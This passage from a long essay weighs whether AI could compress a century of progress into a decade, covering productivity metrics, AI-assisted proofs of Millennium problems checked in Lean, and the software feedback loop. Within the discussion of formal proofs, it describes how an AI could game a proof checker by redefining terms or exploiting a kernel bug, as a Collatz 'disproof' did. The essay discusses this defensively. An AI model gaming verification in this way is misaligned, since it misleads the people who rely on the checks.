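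| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |

Estimates fairly consistently show research productivity falling, but the size of the fall depends heavily on whose research is counted. For chips, Bloom and colleagues find an 8-fold fall with a narrow count of relevant research and a 347-fold fall if they count only Intel's.

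Whether progress is measured in percentage or absolute terms matters just as much. Yields of the four crops studied roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. If the next century repeats that percentage growth, yields will rise 3.5-fold. If it repeats the growth in bushels per acre, they will rise only 1.9-fold. Both count as a century of progress at the recent rate, so doubling yields in ten years would meet the second standard but fall well short of the first.

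Counting drug approvals has a different weakness, because it gives equal weight to a cure and a slight improvement on an existing pill. Bloom and colleagues note that only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes, so they also estimate the years of life that medical research saves. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But it had risen substantially in the decade before 1985, so a baseline from that decade alone would have suggested that cancer research was getting easier.

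### The disruption index

Bibliometricians have tried to measure breakthroughs directly from citations. The disruption index puts a number on the idea that later papers cite a disruptive paper without its sources:

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ).

Here *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ the number that cite only the references. If those numbers are 40, 20 and 40, the index is 0.2. It runs from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive).

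In the study of 45 million papers that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on, the average disruption score fell steeply after 1945. But Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the papers that cite it can't also be recorded as citing its references. A bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with that score. When they checked 100 papers with no recorded references, 93 had references that the database had missed. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes older science look more disruptive.

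*Nature* published their critique in August 2026, along with a reply. VUB, the critics' university, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, though the published title says only that data errors "can partially drive" it. In an earlier version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) applied the critics' exclusions to the critics' own data and still found that the average paper fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. That dataset included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books by Dr. Seuss, and they showed that a fifth of the works they could match in it were not research.

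Some decline probably remains after the correction. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The team includes the original authors, and many of the studies use the same index and so share its flaws. But a few use other evidence, such as the text of patents or the similarity of car models.

A more serious question is whether the index measures breakthroughs. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested it on 10.7 million papers. A Nobel-winning paper outscored a randomly chosen one only 53 per cent of the time, while a plain citation count ranked the Nobel paper higher more than 99 per cent of the time. Prizes may reward fame more than disruption, which would favour the plain count, but an index of breakthroughs should still do better than 53 per cent.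 Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that Iraq and Nigeria have the highest shares of "disruptive" papers in one recent dataset. They suspect the index reflects national citation habits.

Even a flawless disruption index couldn't detect a century of progress in a decade, because it is usually reported as an average per paper. If AI brought ten times as many breakthroughs and ten times as many papers, the average would stay the same, or might even fall. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) shows that the index drops as the literature grows, whatever the papers contain. The usual version also requires five years of citations, which is half the decade.

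### Milestones and life expectancy

Lists of milestones avoid these problems by naming the discoveries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a list for 1925 to 2025 that includes quantum theory, the structure of DNA, penicillin, the internet and GPS. The list conveys what a century of progress means better than any index, but the items were chosen in hindsight. Someone who wanted to show that a decade had produced a century's worth of progress could split one large advance into ten entries, or leave out whatever had not happened.

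Life expectancy is harder to manipulate, and Bloom and colleagues find that it grows by a steady number of years instead of a steady percentage. Americans have gained 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so a century of progress at that rate would add 18 years. At the rate of the first half of the twentieth century, 3.8 years per decade, it would add 38.

But life expectancy responds slowly to medicine and quickly to other things, such as epidemics and drug overdoses. It can also make a great advance look small. Ending all deaths from cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people saved would be old and would die of something else fairly soon. Even if cancer deaths fell by 95 per cent, as Amodei hopes, that would supply less than a fifth of the 18 years.

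The choice of yardstick matters because these measures often disagree. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) review at least five ways of measuring research productivity and conclude that "they do not move together". Researchers who adopt language models post 24 to 89 per cent more preprints, depending on their field and background. AI-assisted papers also receive a growing share of citations, and experiments show faster writing and coding. The review finds no similar gains in novelty, disruption or breakthroughs. However, the studies it cites on these outcomes appeared between 2011 and 2023 and mostly cover years before researchers had these tools, so they can't show how AI has affected breakthroughs. Scientists' own reports of time saved can't show this either, because they measure effort.

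### How the fields add up

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure progress in each field, they would still have to combine the fields, and the method of combining them can matter more than the measurements. Suppose there are five equally important fields, and one advances 50 times as fast as before while the other four don't speed up at all.

| Method | Calculation | Average speed-up | Progress in ten years |
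|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (50 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 | 10.8 | 108 years |
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of 50 | 2.2 | 22 years |
| Harmonic mean | 5 / (1/50 + 4) | 1.24 | 12 years |
| Median | Middle value | 1 | 10 years |

The same decade therefore counts as either more than a century of progress or little more than a decade, depending on which mean is used. The harmonic mean suits the weak-link case, where every advance needs equal work from all five fields in turn. The arithmetic mean suits fields that can fully make up for one another. The geometric mean lies between them and treats a doubling in any field as equally valuable.

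MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on the arithmetic mean when they argue that fast fields alone could supply a century's worth of progress. This is reasonable for knowledge, since a theorem is worth having even if medicine makes no progress. It is less convincing for technology, which their claim is about. GPS needed rockets, atomic clocks, electronics and the theory of relativity, and fifty times as much progress in electronics would not have put a satellite in orbit without rockets.

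Even under the arithmetic mean, the average speed-up depends heavily on how the fields are weighted. If a field has weight *w* and runs *s* times as fast while everything else stays the same, the average speed-up is 1 + *w*(*s* − 1). A field with a fifth of the weight has to run 46 times as fast to bring the average to ten. A field with a hundredth of the weight, which may be more than pure mathematics would get if the weights followed research spending, has to run 901 times as fast. The average also depends on where the boundaries between fields are drawn. Splitting the fast field in the example into two and giving all six fields equal weight raises the average from 10.8 to 17.3, even though the number of discoveries is unchanged.

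Official statistics also have this problem. *Total Factor Productivity and the Measurement of Neutral Technology* (Moura, 2020) shows that standard TFP mixes technology that improves the whole economy with technology that improves particular industries. Moura separated the two and found that economy-wide progress had slowed dramatically since the mid-1970s.

### Discovery and use

A discovery and its use can be decades apart. American factories gained little from electric motors until the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations, because owners had to redesign whole buildings to benefit from the motors. New drugs need factories to make them and doctors to prescribe them. A proof or a piece of software can spread within days, although people may take much longer to find a use for it.

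TFP and life expectancy measure the use of discoveries, while papers and most milestones measure discovery itself. The difference is large when progress is accelerating. On the smooth exponential path to a century in a decade, the first five years bring 14 years' worth of discoveries. If every discovery takes five years to reach users, the first half of the decade brings into use only five years' worth of earlier discoveries, made at the old pace, and the second half brings those 14 years' worth. By the end of the decade, scientists will have discovered a century's worth of technology, but people will have gained the use of only 19 years' worth.

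Someone who looked only at productivity statistics could therefore miss a century's worth of discovery while it was happening. The opposite mistake is to blame disappointing statistics indefinitely on the lag between discovery and use. A fair test would measure discovery and use separately and set a deadline for each.

### A test that could fail

New drugs are a good example because Amodei's forecast covers them and regulators keep careful records. The numbers below are invented, but a real measurement could use the same rules.

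A panel would begin by listing 400 diseases and the result that would count as a major advance for each. For Alzheimer's disease, this might be a randomised trial in which treated patients decline at most half as fast as the control group over two years. For pancreatic cancer, it might be a treatment that raises five-year survival from about 13 per cent to 40 per cent. The list has to be long because researchers could otherwise reach every milestone before making a century's worth of progress.

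The panel would then apply the same standard to the past 30 years, since a single decade can be unusual. Suppose it finds 90 advances, or three a year. At that rate, an ordinary decade would bring 30 and a century 300. Assuming a constant rate is reasonable because Bloom and colleagues found little trend in the number of new drugs even as research effort rose ninefold.

The start date also needs a rule, because Amodei counts from the arrival of powerful AI, and people could keep saying it hasn't arrived. For a related purpose, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI having automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. A test based on drugs could use a similar trigger, with independent assessors to declare when it has been met.

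The judges should be doctors and statisticians with no stake in AI or drug companies. They would see trial results without the maker's name or any mention of AI. Two groups should score the same results separately, to show how much the verdict depends on who is judging. The panel could also keep half of the list of targets sealed until the end, to stop companies from working only on the targets they can see.

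Discoveries that nobody foresaw are the hardest to score. A panel in 1997 might have listed better control of diabetes, but it would probably not have guessed that some of the resulting drugs would also cause large weight loss. The score should include such surprises, since few people in 1925 could have listed the transistor or the internet, but counting them generously would let enthusiasts inflate the total. A workable rule is to compare each surprise with the listed advances by the years of healthy life it could save, and give it the same credit as the nearest match. The judges would have to credit surprises from the past 30 years in the same way, and raise the baseline to include them. They should also publish the score without surprises, so that readers can see how much the surprises add.

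If the baseline stayed at three advances a year, 300 in ten years would confirm a century of discovery in this field. A total of 150 would be a fivefold speed-up, which would transform medicine but fail the test. Chance alone could easily raise the total from an expected 30 to 40, so 40 would be weak evidence of any speed-up. The second score would have its own baseline and a later deadline, and it would count an advance only once half of eligible patients were receiving it.

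A count after five years would be useful but not decisive. On the smooth exponential path, the judges would have recorded about 42 advances by then, compared with 15 at the old pace. If they had recorded only 15, the field could still reach 300, but it would have to average 19 times its old pace for the rest of the decade.

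## What AI solutions to famous mathematical problems show

Mathematicians already keep lists of the advances that would count, like the panel's list of diseases. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for each solution. People solved one in the next 25 years. In September 2026 a team of AI agents solved a second, and in November a mathematician working with AI solved a third. So AI has now proved theorems that had stumped mathematicians for decades, which was one part of the thought experiment. It is less clear how much these results add to mathematics, or what they imply for sciences that need laboratories.

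### The results of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether some part of the fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blowup. OpenAI's agents found a blowup, which Smithsonian magazine describes as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. Their solution applies a smooth outside force to the fluid, which the official problem statement allows.

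OpenAI began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). About 10,000 agents reached the solution in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a formal version. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the agents' output would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, but that covers every problem they tried. Navier–Stokes used 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, which would cost about $6.5 million.

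The credit is disputed. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released proofs of blowup for several related equations. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their method, which OpenAI denies. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved a stronger result, a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force.

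In October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *Quanta Magazine* counted 377 results, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. One result settles whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients have solutions in fractions. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

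The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about prime numbers. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below any given number, and the error in the estimate depends on where a function called zeta equals zero. The hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line, which keeps the error about as small as it could be. There are roughly 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and the hypothesis implies that the best simple estimate is off by no more than a few trillion. Alpöge proved the hypothesis and a generalised version for related functions on 20 November, after months of work with Claude. He published 17 million lines of computer code but no paper.

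In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported that month. Mathematicians treat two shapes as the same in a loose sense if they can match them up continuously, and in a stricter sense if they can do so smoothly, without creases. The conjecture says that any shape that matches the four-dimensional sphere in the loose sense also matches it in the strict one. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match only in the loose sense. This conjecture differs from the original Poincaré conjecture, the Millennium problem that Grigori Perelman solved without AI.

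### How to check a proof that nobody has read

Nobody has read Alpöge's proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so a mathematician who read 50 pages every working day would need 20 years to finish. Mathematicians still accepted it within about a day, because it is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of logic and the foundations of mathematics.

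Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. This check is mechanical, so it doesn't depend on a reader's understanding or stamina. But it confirms only that the code proves the theorem as stated in the code, which may differ from the theorem its author claims to have proved.

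In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London lists four questions to ask before trusting such a proof. He published the post eight days before Alpöge's announcement, and the Lean community then used the questions as a checklist.

**Does the formal statement match the theorem?** Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The statement in the code is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Errors are harder to spot in longer statements. The start-up Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate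 of them. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement that experts had vetted.

**Does the code compile?** When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

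An AI system could have redefined a term somewhere in the 17 million lines of Alpöge's Lean code so that the theorem became trivial. To rule this out, the community put Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. The code could also have assumed the answer as an extra axiom, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

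**Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?** A few months earlier, in July, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about sequences of numbers, passed Lean's kernel because of a missing check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that it also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days and began building checkers that come with proofs of their own soundness. One of these, con-leche, accepted the Riemann proof.

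Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche and its soundness proof under heavy human supervision (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). AI therefore wrote both the Riemann proof and a checker that approved it. However, Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, and several other checkers by different programmers also accepted the Riemann proof, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

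Buzzard found that 290 theorems in the October release came with Lean code, but that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every paper's main theorem. A sign error led it to withdraw three papers that had no Lean code.

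A formal proof can also differ from the paper published with it. Torres, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen report in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem still stands, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the paper. But a mathematician who studies the paper may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

The same week showed how much faster formal checking is. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil said that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

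### How much people contributed

| Result | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | OpenAI staff chose the problem and carried ideas between teams of agents | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours |
| October release | Supplied the problems, usually with one prompt each | Usually one agent, for the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (November) | Alpöge and Buckmaster directed the work | Heavy assistance |
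| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge guided Claude for months | Generated the proof |

OpenAI's staff played an active part in the work in September. Dan Roberts, a researcher there, told The New York Times that their role was like that of a bumble bee cross-pollinating different groups (*OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*, 2026). Rumours that the problem had been solved also helped, because someone who hears that a famous problem has been solved knows that it can be, and is more willing to spend millions of dollars on it.

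Alpöge and Buckmaster's September proofs extended an earlier approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who construct a blowup by adding ever finer ripples to a flow. Terence Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking arguments with "significant AI input" into an acceptable form.

In the September run, OpenAI set agents to work with little help on every open Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis. They solved Navier–Stokes but evidently failed on the Riemann hypothesis, although more than half of the tokens went on other problems. Alpöge succeeded on it eleven weeks later. His expertise may have made the difference, but so may a different model or more time, and nobody has run the comparison that would separate these explanations.

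The October results needed the least help, and they are the best evidence for the view that quantity matters. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on 9 per cent and fully solved about 6 per cent. They very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between about $2,000 and $17,000. A company could repeat this on any problem it had the computing power to try, but it could not repeat Alpöge's work so easily, because few people know enough number theory to guide an AI system for months. Leech and colleagues also note that the strongest number theory result of the release did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, which suggests that the hardest problems still need more than that procedure.

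### Decades of mathematics or a few famous items

People solved one Millennium problem in 26 years, and in 2026 AI helped to solve two in under three months. By that count, the year brought decades of progress, but two is a very small sample, and people picked these problems because they were famous.

The October release gives a larger sample, with results on 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as most important. If mathematicians would otherwise have solved 2 per cent of the remaining problems each year, they would have taken about ten years to solve 90. At 1 per cent a year they would have taken about twenty, and at 4 per cent about five. By this measure, the release was equivalent to about a decade of work on famous problems, though the 2 per cent is a guess and some of the 90 results may be partial solutions.

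Counting papers gives a different answer. Mathematicians publish roughly 100,000 papers a year, so 722 is less than three days' worth. Most of those papers introduce definitions, work out examples or simplify old proofs rather than solve a famous problem, and many of the famous problems come from that work.

Solved problems also can't simply be added up, because their results can overlap. The strongest number theory result in October showed that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they could lie, the first result of its kind. It limits the error in the estimated number of primes below 10^24 to roughly 10^21, or about 5 per cent of the total. The Riemann hypothesis, proved in November, implies all of this and far more, so scoring both results in full would count some of the same progress twice.

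A stricter standard is whether mathematicians understand more than they did before. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that the goal of mathematics is understanding, though answers are useful. He thinks answers can't be separated from understanding even for practical purposes, because people who lack the understanding don't know which questions to ask.

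By that standard, the three results of 20 November differ a lot. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks them by how far people have "digested" them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The Navier–Stokes paper is technically readable and its strategy is clear, but someone still has to write it up properly. The Riemann proof exists only in Lean, and Tao expects digesting it to take some time.

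Before any of the three appeared, and five days before OpenAI announced its solution, Tao (2026) had already warned on Mastodon that a mainly AI-generated answer to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. People learn from the effort of solving a problem, and he compared leaving that effort to AI with having machines lift weights for you at the gym. Kapoor and Narayanan raised the same concern about Thurston's theorems.

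There are some signs that the solutions are leading to new research. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says that the Erdős disproof of May had inspired further work by August. Leech and colleagues point to a follow-up to the October result on zeta that appeared only days after the release. But papers that cite a theorem may use only the result, not the ideas in its proof.

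The Riemann proof could be the most revealing case. In March, Tao said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If it contains a new connection that other mathematicians can use, the proof will be worth far more than the solution to one problem, and it will count against Zahavy's claim that language models can't form new explanations. If it only combines known methods on a scale that no person could manage, then AI can get further with existing ideas than Tao expected, and people may learn little from the proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell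 yet.

The results of 2026 include much more than a few famous solutions. If we count only settled questions, they probably represent a decade or more of progress, but they don't yet represent decades of mathematics as mathematicians usually mean it.

### What carries over to other sciences

These results have very little direct use outside mathematics. Engineers already know where the Navier–Stokes equations work, and Plus magazine assures readers that the result doesn't make planes unsafe. Tao likewise expected no radical change in how people model weather or climate. Number theorists had long assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true and had worked out what would follow from it. If these results matter for medicine or materials, it is as evidence of what AI can do.

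The first argument that mathematics is special is that a model can train on an unlimited supply of problems, with a computer checking its answers and rewarding the correct ones.

Checking also helps while the system works. Small errors add up over a long chain of steps, but with a reliable check after every step, the system can retry whatever fails. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes 100 steps in about 101 attempts. Without checks, a proof of 17 million lines would be hopeless at almost any realistic error rate. In biology, the check may be an experiment that takes six weeks, so 101 attempts made one after another would take more than eleven years.

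Failed attempts are also cheap in mathematics. OpenAI could pose 4,000 problems and publish those on which the model made progress. If a system proposed 4,000 drug candidates and each needed a $20,000 laboratory test, the tests would cost $80 million. If 6 per cent of the candidates worked, those 240 would still face trials in patients. Mathematical problems also come precisely stated, whereas biologists often have to work out what to ask.

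The history of computer chess is a reason for caution about generalising from AI's results in mathematics. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a comparison that De Toffoli and Duede (2026) examine in *After Math*. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, made no difference to biology, and chess turned out to be a poor guide to what computers would do next.

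The best argument on the other side is that Deep Blue could only play chess, while the systems that produced the results of 2026 are general models. Claude models, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, also designed Anthropic's protein binders. People also use GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the formal Navier–Stokes proof, for ordinary office work. Long proofs also require skills that other research needs, such as breaking a problem into parts, abandoning a bad approach and keeping track of thousands of intermediate results.

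The speed of improvement is further evidence. OpenAI's first solution to a fairly famous problem came exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement. If other fields follow the same path with a delay, modest results in them today are a poor guide to next year's results. Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar inference about AI research.

Both cases can be partly right because they apply to different steps of research. Mathematics is probably a good leading indicator for work that a computer can check quickly, including much of software, algorithm design and theoretical physics. Con-leche is an early example outside pure mathematics, since Claude had to write a working program as well as prove it sound. For slower sciences, the results show that the thinking could become much faster, but the steps that stay slow would still limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law describes.

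It remains uncertain how quickly AI's performance falls as checking gets slower and less reliable. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. For its October release, OpenAI said how many problems it had tried as well as how many it had solved. To find out how much checking matters, laboratories could publish the same two numbers for questions in physics, chemistry and biology, chosen in advance and grouped by how long each answer takes to check. If the success rate in chemistry were close to the 6 per cent in mathematics, the special conditions of mathematics would matter less than they seem to. If success rates fell almost to zero wherever a check took longer than a day, an AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis would be a poor guide to how AI would perform in the rest of science.

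## Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI researchers can check many ideas within hours by changing the code that trains a small model, running it and seeing whether the score improves. If slow checking is what limits AI in other sciences, AI research should be one of the first fields to speed up. It is also the only field whose results could directly produce better researchers, once AI systems do the research. This possibility is called the software feedback loop.

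### How the loop works

Software performance is the amount of useful work a company gets out of a given set of chips. Suppose AI systems do all of the company's research and it buys no new chips. When the systems find improvements that double software performance, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the easiest improvements have already been found, so the next doubling takes more work. Progress accelerates only if it takes less than twice as much.

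The balance depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software performance doubles when cumulative research input (all the research anyone has done so far) doubles once. To double performance, cumulative input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, and the AI researchers do it at twice the speed. So each doubling takes

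2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a month | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

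Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has grown roughly threefold a year, and at that pace ten doublings take more than six years. Even at an *r* of 0.8, where the loop gradually slows down, the company in the table would fit those six years of software progress into two. But the first row starts with a doubling in one month, which assumes that AI has already made software research seven or eight times as fast as it used to be.

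At an *r* of 1.2, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within about nine months, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic and expect frictions to bend it into an S-shaped curve well before it reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows where those frictions would begin in AI research. Training time may be one of them. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train, a doubling every 11 days is possible only through improvements that work on models the company has already trained.

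### What anyone knows about *r*

In the idea production function, *r* corresponds to *λ*/*β*, which is only about 0.3 for the whole economy with MacAskill and Moorhouse's values. A self-sustaining loop therefore requires far higher returns to research in AI software than in technology generally.

If AI takes over AI research, progress can accelerate as long as each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* concludes that it probably does, because AI software has been improving faster than research effort has been growing. A later Forethought model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden uses a central estimate of 1.2 software doublings per doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually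 complete development records, and about 1.4 for computer vision. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, and they come from years when people did nearly all the research.

The main weakness is that "research input" can mean several things. During steady growth, *r* is the number of times software performance doubles in a year divided by the number of times research input does. A threefold yearly gain in software is 1.58 doublings. Suppose the number of researchers grows by half each year (0.58 doublings) and computing power for experiments grows fourfold (2 doublings), as computing power for the largest training runs has. Then *r* is 2.7 if only people count, 0.8 if only computing power counts and 1.2 if the two count equally. Staff and computing power grew together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which of them produced the gains. The software figure is uncertain too.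 Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold a year, which would raise all three values of *r* by about 60 per cent.

### Whether experiments need more chips

The loop multiplies AI researchers, but they must share a fixed number of chips for testing their ideas. If thinking and experiments matter equally, so that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of each, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only 41 per cent faster. Each doubling of performance then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.5) times as long as the last. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long, so progress slows. It would speed up only if *r* were above 2.

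That result assumes that a useful experiment will keep needing the same amount of computing power. If each doubling of software performance also halves that amount, the AI researchers can run twice as many experiments, and the ratio goes back to 0.89. Much of the dispute is about this assumption. Experiments on models of a fixed ability need less computing power every year. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and testing those may always take a large share of the company's chips.

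In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies that use the same total computing power but have very different staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | A week | A year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above the present median | The present mixture | All world-class |

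The essay compares three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a present-day company. AutomatedCorp's researchers are AIs that think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp falls short of NormalCorp in labour by about as much as NormalCorp falls short of AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt, the essay's main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output for the year in a tenth of that time or less. If losing that much labour slows a company at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount ought to speed it up at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp is about 20-fold.

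The comparison already allows for crowding, the tendency of extra people to help less and less. This is why AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, while SlowCorp has a fifth of it. With the exponents the essay uses, cutting staff fivefold slows progress by a factor of 3.1, and raising it 50-fold speeds progress up by a factor of 3.2.

A sceptic can accept that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would grow far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly more with a hundred times as much. The weak-link model from economics gives a similar result. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weight on labour and computing power, a company works 25 times more slowly with a fiftieth of the labour, but only 1.96 times as fast with 50 times the labour.

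Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's companies happen to be at such a turning point. Researchers in 2025 used over ten million times as much computing power as the makers of AlexNet, an image-recognition model, used in 2012, and more computing power kept helping throughout that period. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Slow corporations* replies that progress may be limited by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that this number did not grow over that time. SlowCorp would also do badly partly because its methods were designed for a larger staff, and AutomatedCorp has no equivalent handicap.

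The thought experiment is useful because it requires sceptics to say where extra labour stops helping. To find out whether they are right, someone would have to change the amount of research labour and measure the effect. AI companies have started to do this by giving their researchers AI agents.

### Feeling faster and being faster

METR, an evaluation group, found good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. AI made them take 19 per cent longer, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 per cent.

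The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives different results for newer ones. Among programmers who returned from the original trial, AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18 per cent, though the uncertainty ran from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited programmers saved about 4 per cent. Both figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers would no longer submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, a problem that makes such trials harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

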